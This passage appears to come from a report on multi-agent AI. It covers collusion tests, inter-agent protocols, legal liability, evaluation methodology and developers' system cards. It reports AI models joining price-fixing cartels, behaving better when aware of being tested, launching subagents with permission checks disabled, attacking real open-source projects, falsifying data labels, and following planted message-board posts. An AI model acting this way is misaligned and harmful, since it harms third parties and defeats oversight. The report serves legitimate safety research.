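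**Reports from agents** would be valuable because participants can see things that outsiders can't, but so far there is little reason to rely on them. None of the roughly 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board raised the alarm. In Vending-Bench, agents have a tool for reporting unfair behaviour. The tool led Opus 4.8 to consider the risk of being reported, but the model still sometimes joined a cartel.

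An operator can test its own agent by having a scripted competitor propose a price floor, then recording whether the agent accepts, declines or reports the proposal. The proposal should come in several forms, including a vague one about keeping the market stable, and the agent should sometimes stand to lose money by refusing. Good behaviour is less reassuring if the agent recognised the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative study of a different kind of cheating, found that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment measured agents' behaviour.

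## Connecting agents that belong to different organisations

Agents that belong to different organisations have many legitimate reasons to deal with each other. Suppose a café owner tells an AI agent to buy a coffee grinder for no more than $900, delivered by Friday, and a kitchen-equipment shop sells grinders through its own agent. Neither business can read the instructions given to the other's agent or shut that agent down. The purchase involves eight steps, and no single standard covers them all.

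| Step | What the purchase needs | What exists in late 2026 | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the seller | The address of the shop's agent and what it can do | A2A agent cards | A shared registry |
| Proving identity | Evidence that the agent belongs to the shop | Signed agent cards | Whether the shop is honest |
| Proving authority | Evidence that the owner allowed the purchase | OAuth permissions, AP2 mandates | An agreed standard for agents |
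| Exchanging messages | A common format | A2A | Whether both sides mean the same thing |
| Agreeing terms | Price, voltage, delivery date, warranty | Structured data inside messages | Whether the terms are good |
| Paying | A payment within the owner's limits | AP2 and the card networks' own systems | Compatibility between systems |
| Keeping a record | Proof of what each side agreed | Signed mandates, each side's logs | A shared record of the conversation |
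| Settling a dispute | Someone with the power to decide | Card disputes, courts | Rules for agents' mistakes |

### Finding the shop and talking to it

A protocol is a set of rules for the format and order of messages. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, is the main protocol for messages between agents. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) explains that each agent has a public "agent card" that lists its abilities and address. Another agent can use the card to decide whether to send that agent a task.

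Before A2A, companies had to write custom code for each pair of systems they wanted to connect. Connecting each of 20 buyers' systems to each of 30 sellers' systems would take 600 integrations. With a shared protocol, each system implements the protocol once, so the total is 50.

An agent card is useful only to an agent that knows where to find it. A2A's roadmap still includes work on registries, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) compared nine protocols and found that decentralised discovery, which needs no central directory, is rare. The café's agent will therefore probably depend on a marketplace or search engine to suggest shops. Whoever runs that service has considerable power, since shopping agents in Microsoft's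 simulated market usually accepted the first offer they received.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the standard for connecting agents to outside software. The shop's agent might use MCP to check the stock database and A2A to answer the café's agent. A tool's provider can label it as read-only or destructive, but the MCP project's blog describes these labels as hints, so an agent that trusts an unknown provider's "read-only" label could still change something.

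The two agents also need a message format. Free text can express almost anything, but a model has to interpret every message, which costs money and allows misunderstandings. A fixed format costs less to process but covers only what its designers anticipated. Sander and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between versatility, efficiency and portability (how easily any agent can adopt the protocol). All the agent-to-agent protocols they studied combine text with structured data, and two of the nine let agents negotiate a format as they go. They expect several layered protocols to coexist in the long run.

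No format guarantees good terms. A2A can carry an offer of $880 and a reply of $820, but it does not help the café's agent judge whether $880 is too much.

### Proving identity and authority

The café's agent needs a way to check that it is dealing with the real shop. Version 1.0 of A2A, released in March 2026, added signed agent cards. The shop signs its card with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key issued the card and that nobody has altered it since. The café still needs a reason to believe the key belongs to the shop, because a fraudster can just as easily sign a card for a fake shop.

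The shop, in turn, needs to know that the café's agent is allowed to spend the owner's money. Many websites already use OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an app limited access to an account without sharing the password. An ordinary OAuth permission might let an agent use a shopping account without necessarily limiting it to buying one grinder, for up to $900, before Friday.

The group that maintains OAuth met several times in September 2026 to discuss whether the protocol's long-standing assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, cautions that the proposals under discussion are at different stages and that discussing a proposal does not make it a standard.

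Authority becomes harder to check when agents delegate. If the café's agent starts a subagent to compare prices, the subagent should get only the permissions it needs for that job, which don't include paying. Reid and colleagues warn that agents tend to assume that requests from other agents have already been approved. This can produce a "confused deputy", an agent that uses its own legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. Checking each request against the owner's original permission, instead of trusting the agent that passed it on, reduces this risk.

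The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in without passwords, says in *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* that the missing pieces include a consistent way to verify what a user intended and a reliable way for services to validate an agent's identity. Some users may have to give their agents their passwords. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced a working group on these problems, alongside work on payments. Members from Visa and Mastercard chair the payments group.

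### Paying within the owner's limits

A valid card number used to be reasonable evidence that the cardholder wanted a purchase, but Mastercard points out that an agent can use valid credentials for a purchase the user did not intend. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, addresses this with mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised.

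The first version of AP2 had three kinds of mandate. An intent mandate sets out the conditions under which the agent may buy. A cart mandate records the user's approval of particular items at a particular price. A payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved. If the owner is at the screen, she can approve the exact grinder before the agent pays; otherwise the agent has to rely on conditions she signed earlier. *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* (Nawrocki, 2026) reports that a new version released in April supports these "human not present" purchases, such as buying concert tickets the moment they go on sale.

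Software can easily check whether $880 is below $900 or Thursday is before Friday, but it can't easily check a condition such as "quiet enough for a small café". A mandate therefore protects the owner only as far as she can state her wishes in terms a program can test.

AP2 is one of several specifications for purchases by agents. Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, records what a user authorised and is compatible with AP2. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, specifies how an agent completes a checkout with a merchant. The x402 protocol lets a web server require payment, usually in digital currency, before it answers a request. This suits small purchases of data better than purchases of physical goods.

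These systems don't yet interoperate well. According to an event page for GFTN's *Agentic Commerce* session in November 2026, there are at least half a dozen competing protocols for identity, authorisation and payment, and the platforms that process agents' transactions have not converged on any of them. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) describes an effort to connect some of these protocols. *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (PYMNTS, 2026) warns merchants against waiting for one protocol to win, because probably none will.

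### Keeping a record for disputes

PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* lists three questions about any agent's purchase: whether the consumer authorised it, whether the agent followed instructions, and whether anyone can prove it if something goes wrong. A signed mandate helps with the first, and the second requires comparing the mandate with the order. But if the shop's agent promised a two-year warranty that the shop does not offer, and the promise appears only in the agents' conversation, neither document settles the dispute.

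The simplest precaution is for both agents to sign a list of the final terms, including the warranty, before payment. Each business would keep a copy, and neither could alter the terms later without invalidating the other's signature. Each should also keep its own log of the whole conversation, since the list may omit a promise that affected the decision to buy.

Banks and card networks may soon see more of this evidence. EMVCo, the technical body behind chip-card specifications, has released a draft framework for agent payments and asked for comments. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would let the parties to a card payment find out what the consumer authorised an agent to do, information they don't routinely share today.

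### How widely the protocols are used

MCP is by far the most established protocol. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Claude all support it. The July 2026 version made MCP stateless, so servers no longer have to store sessions and any copy of a server can answer any request. This makes large services easier to run, though Jones (2026) notes that the changes break compatibility and create work for developers.

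More than 150 organisations supported A2A by April 2026, up from about 50 a year earlier, and more than 60 supported AP2. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have built A2A into their cloud platforms. These figures come from the foundations that host the protocols. An organisation can support a standard without sending much traffic over it, and neither foundation reports how many tasks pass between agents of different companies.

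At least one large deployment connects agents from different companies. Huawei uses A2A to connect Celia, the assistant in its phone operating system, with agents inside other companies' apps. Tencent's WeChat is among the first major apps to connect to phone makers' assistants this way, which lets users start a message or a call through the assistant. These are narrow tasks under agreed rules, and they are much simpler than negotiating with an unfamiliar agent.

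Consumers are adopting agents before the standards are in place. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) cites figures from Meta showing that 10 million people in the United States downloaded its Muse agent within 40 days. Shopping was the agent's most common use, and purchases averaged more than $200. But an agent can shop through an ordinary website, so these figures do not show that sellers have agents too.

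### Which controls survive outside one organisation

The protocols replace some of what a company loses when it deals with agents it does not govern. Reid and colleagues organise safeguards by who can apply them. Some safeguards prevent failures, some limit the damage afterwards, and "foundational" controls such as identity and logging make the others possible. The table applies their three governance tiers to the grinder purchase.

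| Control | One organisation | Agreed rules | Open network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required message format | The organisation imposes it | The marketplace imposes it | Each side can only refuse unclear messages |
| Identity | The organisation knows its own agents | The marketplace checks members | Each side checks whatever evidence the other offers |
| Logs | One organisation can see everything | The rules can require members to share logs | Each side has only its own |
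| Stopping a faulty agent | The organisation stops any agent | The owner stops it, or the marketplace suspends it | The other side can only block it |

A required message format helps agents notice missing information. Reid and colleagues describe a travel assistant that sends a booking agent a plain-text request without a departure city. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the request were a form, the agent would see the empty departure field and stop to ask. The café's order could go wrong in the same way if it left out the voltage. A marketplace can make voltage a required field for every seller, while on an open network the café's agent can only insist on it and go elsewhere if the shop refuses.

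Under agreed rules, many controls are still available, but a company has to persuade others to adopt them or choose a marketplace that already has. On open networks, a company's most dependable control is over its own agent. It can restrict what the agent does there, for example by letting it request quotes but not pay. It can also adopt voluntary shared standards, but these help only when the counterparty has adopted them too.

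Reid and colleagues identify gaps that neither individual organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close. The dangers they discuss include populations of agents that copy themselves, take over shared infrastructure, or together acquire capabilities that none of them has alone and no principal approved. A shop can block one such agent and a card network can refuse its payments, but neither can see what the whole population is doing or has authority over it. Governments could create a body with that authority, though one country's regulator would still reach only part of an international network.

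### Who has to honour the deal

The word "agent" is misleading because in law an agent is normally a person who can act for another, and an AI agent is not a legal person. It can't own money, sign a contract for itself or be sued. The law treats its actions as those of a person or company that uses it.

American law recognised contracts made by automated systems before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted, allows two automated systems to form a contract even if no human knew about or reviewed the terms. Under the federal E-SIGN Act, a contract is not invalid merely because an electronic agent made it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The United Nations' trade-law commission adopted a model law with a similar approach in 2024, but it has force only where countries enact it. The café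 owner therefore can't normally get out of the purchase by saying she never saw the order.

The outcome is less certain if her agent ignores the limit and pays $950. A principal is usually bound by a human agent's actions if the principal's own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. Courts may well reason the same way about software, since the owner chose it and gave it access to her money. But a shop that had received a mandate capped at $900 could hardly claim to have believed that the agent was authorised to spend more, so the mandate may also protect the owner in court.

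The shop would also find it hard to disown the warranty promise. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him. As a small-claims decision, it doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply equally if the customer had used an agent.

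Contracts that agents make by mistake are harder to judge. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), trading programs on a Singapore platform exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a technical failure. The platform reversed the trades, and Singapore's highest court held that it had no right to. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer knew and intended. That worked because the program followed fixed rules. Nobody writes a language model's offers in advance, so a court may not be able to decide such a case by looking at what a programmer knew.

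Card protections fill only part of the gap. American law limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but use by someone with actual or apparent authority does not count as unauthorised. A cardholder has a clear claim if a thief steals her card, but if her own agent buys the wrong grinder, the bank may argue that she authorised the agent. How far that argument goes is unsettled.

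### When two agents cause harm together

Suppose the café's agent never mentions voltage, the shop's agent guesses wrong, and the grinder overheats and starts a fire that causes $100,000 of damage in the flat upstairs. The tenant has no contract with either business. Under ordinary negligence law, she has to show that a business failed to take reasonable care and that this contributed to the fire.

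If a court finds both at fault, say 60% for the shop and 40% for the café, how much the tenant can collect from each depends on where they are. Under joint and several liability, the tenant can collect the full $100,000 from either one, which can then seek a contribution from the other. Some American states instead limit each defendant's liability to its own share, so if the café goes bankrupt, the tenant recovers only the shop's $60,000.

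Proving fault may be the greater obstacle. The relevant evidence is split between two companies' logs, and Reid and colleagues note that some failures have no single faulty step. If both businesses chose reputable agents and tested them sensibly, a court might decide that neither was careless, and the tenant would bear the loss. Companies harmed by other companies' agents face a further difficulty when their losses are purely financial, because negligence law often doesn't compensate strangers for such losses.

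The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes some of these cases easier. It covers products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If several suppliers are responsible, each is liable for all of the damage. But the directive applies to those who make or supply the software, not to a café that only uses it. It also excludes purely financial loss and damage to property used only for business. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI.

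Companies that deal with each other regularly can settle many questions by contract, including which log counts as evidence, who pays for a misunderstanding and how much insurance each must hold. Strangers on an open network have no such contract, and neither do third parties affected by what the agents do.

### Proposals for shared infrastructure

In September 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation published a memo on governing systems of agents, based on a workshop of 40 experts held with the Brookings Institution. Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* summarises the memo's five areas for action: standard agent IDs and model registries, tests of how agents behave together, continuous monitoring with automatic containment, incident reporting, and incentives such as liability rules, insurance and procurement standards.

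An agent ID would help the tenant most if it identified a company that is accountable for the agent. A model registry would not be enough, because thousands of businesses may run agents on the same model. Reid and colleagues also want an identifiable party behind every agent, partly because agents are short-lived and threats of dismissal or lawsuits don't deter them. Insurers could then pay victims while the companies argue about fault, and would have a reason to demand good logs.

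Automatic containment is more contentious. Its supporters argue that agents can do damage faster than people can respond, but a system that can halt other companies' agents can also be abused. A company could file false reports to have a competitor's agent suspended during a busy sale. The system would need rules on who can trigger it and how quickly an agent's owner can appeal.

The Scaling Trust programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) instead proposes infrastructure that lets agents make "contracts" securely, by program, at large scale and without intermediaries, according to the summary in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. For the café, this could mean a program that holds the $880 and pays the shop when the courier confirms delivery. Neither side would have to trust the other or pay a marketplace to act as an intermediary.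 The program would still pay for a grinder with the wrong voltage unless someone inspected it, so disputes about quality would need a human or some other trusted judge. A cartel would also find these contracts attractive, because nobody could block them.

ARIA, Google DeepMind and others have joined the foundation in offering grants of up to $1 million for research on agents with different principals. The grants are for work on problems that the market is unlikely to solve.

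Privacy is a serious objection to much of this. A permanent agent ID would let shops and payment companies link a person's purchases, including ones she might prefer to keep separate. Less obviously, a mandate reveals the most the owner will pay if the shop can read the $900 cap. One remedy is selective disclosure, which lets the holder of a signed record reveal only parts of it. The bank could check the limit while the shop learns only that its price is acceptable. The check should come only after the two sides have agreed on a price, so that the shop can't use it to probe for the limit. Sander and colleagues list privacy among the unresolved questions for agent protocols.

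**Costs** are harder for small businesses to bear. A large retailer can support six payment protocols and update its systems when one changes, but a small shop may have to pay a platform to do it. Compulsory registration, audits and insurance would add more fixed costs, which weigh more on a business that sells ten grinders a month than on one that sells ten thousand. Requirements that grow with the value of the transaction would reduce this problem.

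Companies have handed their protocols to neutral bodies to reduce **lock-in**. Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now also hosts A2A, and Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance. Shared control makes it harder for one company to change a protocol to suit itself, although Nawrocki observes that donating AP2 also helps keep Google deeply embedded in the market. Services built on an open protocol can still lock businesses in. If one marketplace holds all the shop's customers, reviews and transaction records, the shop can't easily leave, even if every message there uses A2A. The shop therefore has reason to check, before joining, whether it can take its agent's identity and records elsewhere.

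## Testing how a group of agents will behave

A company that starts fifty agents, or connects one agent to a marketplace of unfamiliar ones, needs some idea of how the agents will behave together before its customers encounter that behavior. Testing each agent alone will miss some of it. Reid and colleagues identify multi-agent evaluation as a gap in current methods, and some of the safeguards they discuss depend on such evaluation.

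### Methods, from small games to real incidents

The table lists the main sources of evidence, starting with the most controlled.

| Method | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Small games | Whether changing one rule changes behaviour | Whether agents act the same way in real work |
| Simulated markets and societies | How many agents' choices add up | Whether real people and businesses would respond like the simulated ones |
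| Long runs in sandboxes | How behaviour develops over hours or days | How common it is, because runs are few |
| Field experiments with real goods | Whether real people gain or lose | What would happen with more people or higher stakes |
| Records of live use | What agents do outside tests | Why they do it, or what the records miss |
| Reconstructed incidents | That a failure can happen, and how | How likely it is |

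In a small game such as the prisoner's dilemma, researchers know every payoff and can change one rule while keeping everything else the same. This let *CoopEval* attribute the rise in cooperation to its contracts. But real work rarely comes down to two possible moves, and models may recognise a famous game. Researchers can check for the effect of recognition by disguising the game, for example as two hotels sharing a laundry, and seeing whether the result holds.

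Simulated societies are older than language-model agents. Melting Pot, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, put agents that learned by trial and error into small video-game worlds, including an orchard where apples grow back only if the players leave some unpicked. It then scored how well the agents did with players they had not met in training. An agent that cooperates only with familiar partners does badly on this test, so the design is still useful for testing any agent that will deal with strangers.

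Concordia, a later Google DeepMind platform, replaces the video game with text. Each agent describes the action it is attempting, and another language model, the game master, decides what happens, much as in a tabletop role-playing game. Researchers can stage a wage negotiation or a town meeting without programming every possible action. But the game master can make mistakes. For example, it might let a buyer spend the same money twice unless ordinary software tracks the balances.

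OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows one way to measure how realistic a simulation is. OpenAI had the new model redo the last turn of past coding tasks from its own staff, while another model simulated the software tools' responses. A judge model then compared each new record with the original and labeled one as real. It chose the simulated record 42.6% of the time, not far below the 50% expected by chance. But this method replays only one turn by one agent. In a group, each changed action alters what the other agents do next, so small inaccuracies could build up.

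Long sandbox runs, such as Anthropic's twelve-hour game-building experiment, can reveal behaviour that takes time to appear. Anderson reports that OpenAI cleared its test agents' message board without noticing what it was, and that the agents eventually set it up again. A test that ended when the board was cleared would have missed this. But long runs are expensive, so researchers rarely repeat them often enough to estimate how common a behaviour is.

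Field experiments add real consequences. In Project Deal, a bad deal left somebody worse off. But the participants were colleagues, and people dealing with strangers might give their agents very different instructions.

Records of live use can show failures that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use of Claude Mythos 5.1 caught cases of the model launching subagents with their permission checks turned off. Such workarounds appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, so a test with 1,000 runs would most likely have missed them. But monitoring counts only what the monitor can detect, and it can't easily show what caused a behaviour, since users choose their own models, tasks and settings.

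Incidents are the most realistic evidence but the hardest to generalise from. According to Anderson, OpenAI had deliberately disabled monitoring systems in the evaluations that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and the models had weaker safeguards against hacking than usual. The incident shows that agents can organise themselves in this way, but not that they would do so often under normal conditions. Researchers also hear about the groups that caused trouble, not similar groups that didn't.

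Researchers learn most from an incident when they turn it into a controlled test. The UK AI Security Institute did this after several models attacked real open-source projects during security testing. It gave GPT-6 Astra similar tasks in a simulation with no real network access and varied the instruction about internet use, whose effect no account of the original incidents could have isolated. Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly.

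### A test procedure

Suppose a wholesaler wants five agents to schedule deliveries at its warehouse. Outside hauliers have agents too, and all the agents book the same loading bays.

The wholesaler should start by naming a failure specific enough to check with a yes-or-no question after every run, such as "Did one of our agents cancel a slot that someone else holds, without permission?" "Do the agents cooperate?" is too vague to test. The wholesaler should also decide in advance what failure rate would stop the launch. If staff choose a measure after reading the results, they can easily settle on one that makes the system look good. Even an honest team that checks 20 unrelated measures should expect about one to look significant by chance.

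The next step is to change one factor at a time. To find out whether the right to cancel bookings causes trouble, the wholesaler can run the same orders with and without that right, keeping the model and prompts the same. If it upgrades the model at the same time, it won't know which change made the difference. To study both changes, it needs to test both the old and new models with and without the right.

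The comparison should include one agent doing the whole job with the same total number of tokens, because a team may otherwise win only by using more tokens. Anthropic ran such an agent when it tested Claude Opus 5 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. Each agent in a team of ten could use a million tokens, and the single agent could use ten million. The team was 5.9 times as fast as that agent, and its score of 93.6% was 3.1 points higher than the best single agent's. In another test, agents had to rebuild programs without seeing the source code, and a team of five reached a given score 2.2 times as fast as one agent.

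Anthropic attributes this second gain to working in parallel and spending more tokens. It calculated the speeds from token counts and tool times instead of timing the runs, so a company's own figures will differ. For the wholesaler, a faster schedule may justify the extra cost if orders change by the minute, but not if it plans overnight. If the models have different prices, the comparison should match total cost instead of tokens.

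The test also needs a realistic mix of models and principals. Five copies of one model may avoid clashes because they share habits that a haulier's agent running on another model may lack. The hauliers' agents should have their own instructions, deadlines and private information, and some runs should include one that is stubborn or dishonest. If every agent in the test works for the wholesaler, the results are weak evidence of how its agents will treat outsiders.

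Finally, the wholesaler should repeat the test with different orders and measure harm to outsiders as well as its own success. A schedule could load all the wholesaler's vans on time by making other companies' drivers wait for three hours. An average can hide such delays, so the results should also show how the worst-affected party did. In a simulated market, the wholesaler should check what customers pay. The agents should start each repetition with clean memories. To see how they change over several days, the wholesaler should treat the whole series of days as one repetition.

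### How many runs are enough

If a failure occurs in a share *p* of *n* independent runs, the usual 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Anthropic ran its three-language migration test 120 times per model. For a result near 50%, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/120), or about 9 percentage points either way. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of experiments. Anthropic's tests of hiring, investment and property decisions had 400 episodes per model, which reduces the margin to about 5 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs.

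Comparing two conditions takes more runs, because both rates are uncertain. With 120 runs per condition and rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 13 percentage points, and with 400 it is about 7. If the wholesaler expects that removing the right to cancel will cut failures from 20% to 10%, it needs about 200 runs per condition for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

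The formula is unreliable when there are very few runs or the rate is near 0% or 100%. Andon Labs saw price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs with Claude Fable 5. An exact calculation puts the true rate between about 43% and 95%, so the test shows that the model can form cartels but gives only a rough idea of how often it does.

Even if *n* runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*. After 120 runs without a failure, the wholesaler can rule out only rates above roughly 2.5%. If it makes one schedule a day, a 2.5% rate would mean about nine failures a year.

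Finding rare failures takes very large tests. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task 10,000 times and found that it falsified data labels in 17 runs. At that rate, a test of only 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of finding no falsified labels.

### Why agents in the same run don't count separately

Running more tests gives more independent evidence than adding agents to each test, because agents in the same run share an environment, read one another's messages and often use the same model. If one of them finds a way to cheat, the rest may copy it.

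Suppose a test has 20 runs with 50 agents each, and half of the 1,000 agents break a rule. If the agents are treated as independent, the margin of error is 3 percentage points. But if all 50 agents break the rule in ten of the runs and none do in the other ten, the test effectively has only 20 independent observations, and the margin is about 22 points.

Most cases fall in between. With *m* agents per run and a correlation of *ρ* between agents in the same run, the effective number of observations is the total number of agents divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. A correlation of 0.2 reduces the 1,000 agents to the equivalent of about 93 and raises the margin of error to 10 points. The simplest solution is to calculate one score per run and compare the runs. The 50 agents that exhausted their wood supply in Minecraft then count as one observation, as do the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board.

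Repeated tasks cause a similar problem. If the wholesaler runs the same four days' orders 100 times each, it will know a lot about those four days but little about others. It would learn more from running 400 different days' orders once each.

When agents share resources, researchers should test a rule meant for all agents by randomly assigning it to whole runs. If the wholesaler gave only some agents in each run the right to cancel, those agents might load more vans by taking slots from the others, while the warehouse loaded no more vans overall.

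### The case for very large experiments

Some alignment researchers want to simulate something close to a whole society of AI agents. They argue that what happens to society depends both on the properties of individual agents and on how those agents interact after deployment. Safety research has traditionally focused on individual agents, so work on their interactions may achieve more per dollar.

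Mathematical theory can prove what follows from a simple model, but it leaves out details that may matter in a large population. Armed forces use war games for this reason, and epidemiologists simulate the movements of individual people. Experiments on AI have an advantage over both, because researchers can test the actual agents instead of stand-ins. They could test whether making commitments more credible does more good than harm, since it makes both threats and promises easier to believe, and whether improving a minority of agents is enough to improve the whole population.

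The main objection is that one AI system may soon become far more capable than all the others. Its goals would then matter most, and money would be better spent on making it safe. Supporters reply that this outcome is far from certain, and that earlier conflict among agents could shape whichever system becomes dominant. Another objection is that capable agents will solve their coordination problems without help. But their owners' interests can still conflict, and the agents may lack the institutions they need to make credible agreements. Supporters accept that the work depends on progress with individual agents, since good rules may achieve little if every agent is untrustworthy.

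One major practical obstacle is the cost of computing. OpenAI's effort on the Navier–Stokes equations, which used 10,000 agents, cost millions of dollars. At $2 million a run, 120 runs would cost $240 million and still cover only one set of starting conditions. It would be cheaper to use many small runs to find interesting effects, then a few large ones to check whether those effects still appear at scale.

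Realism can also conflict with safety. Agents behave most naturally with access to real systems, but they can then do real damage, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Simulating those systems removes the danger, but agents may recognise the test. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, Astra often reasoned that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly identified errors in it. The results are less worrying if Astra attacks only targets it has correctly recognised as fake. But in earlier incidents, other developers' models described real environments as simulated and then attacked them.

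OpenAI checked how much this suspicion might affect its replayed coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% of the original records. Across all 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model had expressed suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags. Other researchers could easily repeat this check, but it misses cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it in writing.

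Nobody can read everything that thousands of agents write, so large experiments also depend on AI judges. Suppose 1% of runs contain a real failure, and a judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the clean runs. It would flag 2.9% of all runs, nearly three times the true rate, and fewer than a third of the flagged runs would contain a real failure. Researchers therefore need to check a random sample by hand, including runs the judge didn't flag.

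The hardest obstacle is that results may not transfer to the real world. OpenAI found that its models reasoned about grading and monitoring almost equally often in replayed and real coding work, which is encouraging for tests of a single agent. To do an equivalent check for a society of agents, researchers would have to follow a simulated population and a real one for months, while companies kept adding new models to the real one. Large experiments may therefore be more useful for learning which rules tend to help than for predicting what will happen.

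### What developers' system cards cover

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a new model's capabilities and safety. On 26 August 2026, Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation wrote that system cards contained almost no tests of groups of agents. The exceptions he named were Vending-Bench Arena and some basic capability tests of Claude Opus 5. The table shows other relevant tests in cards from Anthropic and OpenAI.

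| Card | Date | Test | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | An orchestrator and subagents search the web | Capability |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Subagents search the web | Capability |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Peer teams and subagents search and write programs | Capability |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | Several agents write programs | Capability |
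| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | An agent has the chance to contact others or obey their messages | Conduct |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November 2026 | "Don't Help Peer" | Conduct, judging by its name |

Anderson's statement was slightly too strong even in August. The blog post *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025) describes a test in which Opus directed subagents running on several Claude models. Natural 20's *mythos 5 just got released* reports that Fable 5's subagents scored 93.3% on BrowseComp, more than any single-agent version. These tests measure how well agents work together, not whether they collude or exceed their authority, so Anderson was broadly right about conduct at the time.

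That changed eight days later with GPT-6 Astra's card, which has a section on unintended communication between agents. In tasks closely resembling those that led to the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol speculated about other agents and the possibility of contacting them in 43% of sampled records. Astra did so in under 4%, and arguably tried to make contact in 0.2% of cases.

OpenAI also built a test in which an agent with a browsing task could find a simulated message board. The posts encouraged the agent to disclose private information, promise favours or approve improper access.

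| Response to the message board | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged with the board | 84% | 27% |
| Followed the improper instructions | 52% | 0% |

These results are encouraging, but the test involved only one agent. OpenAI's researchers wrote the messages beforehand, so the test shows how one model responds to a supposed group, not how a real group develops. Anderson suggests that researchers may struggle to invent the kinds of ideas that would spread among agents. OpenAI cautions that finding no failures in these tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

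OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appears to continue this work. According to the contents list in Mowshowitz's review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the card's chapter on alignment and monitoring includes "Don't Help Peer". By contrast, Anthropic's September card has its multi-agent tests in the capabilities chapter, and no heading in its alignment chapter mentions groups of agents.

Tests of how groups of agents behave have begun to appear, but they leave out some of the most common arrangements. OpenAI says none of Astra's communication measurements cover agents that work for the same user in the same session software for Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI had already noticed in internal testing that such agents communicate with one another.

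## Judging whether commercial demand pays for the safety work

Testing groups of agents costs money, and so do the limits, records and shared standards that keep agents from doing harm together. Companies that sell agents have a reason to pay for some of this work, because customers avoid products that fail. If that reason is strong enough, charities and governments can spend their money elsewhere.

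The optimistic argument has four premises:

1. Customers suffer when agents fail together.
2. They can see it happening.
3. They will pay to prevent it.
4. What they pay for also makes the wider system safer.

When a company's coding agents overwrite one another's work, all four premises hold. The company loses working hours, finds the missing changes in its records, and will pay for a tool with better locks, which harm nobody else. For many other failures, only some of the premises hold.

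### Who bears the cost

A company buys a safeguard only if it expects to save more than it spends. Suppose a delivery firm's agents clash with other firms' agents and cause $1 million of losses a year, and the delivery firm bears 20% of those losses. A safeguard costing $300,000 a year would prevent half the losses. Everyone together would save $500,000, but the delivery firm would save only $100,000, so it wouldn't buy the safeguard.

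Let *L* be the total expected loss, *r* the proportion that the safeguard prevents, *s* the firm's share of the loss and *c* the cost. The safeguard is worth having when *rL* > *c*, but the firm buys it only when *srL* > *c*. In this example, the purchase pays off only if the firm bears more than 60% of the losses.

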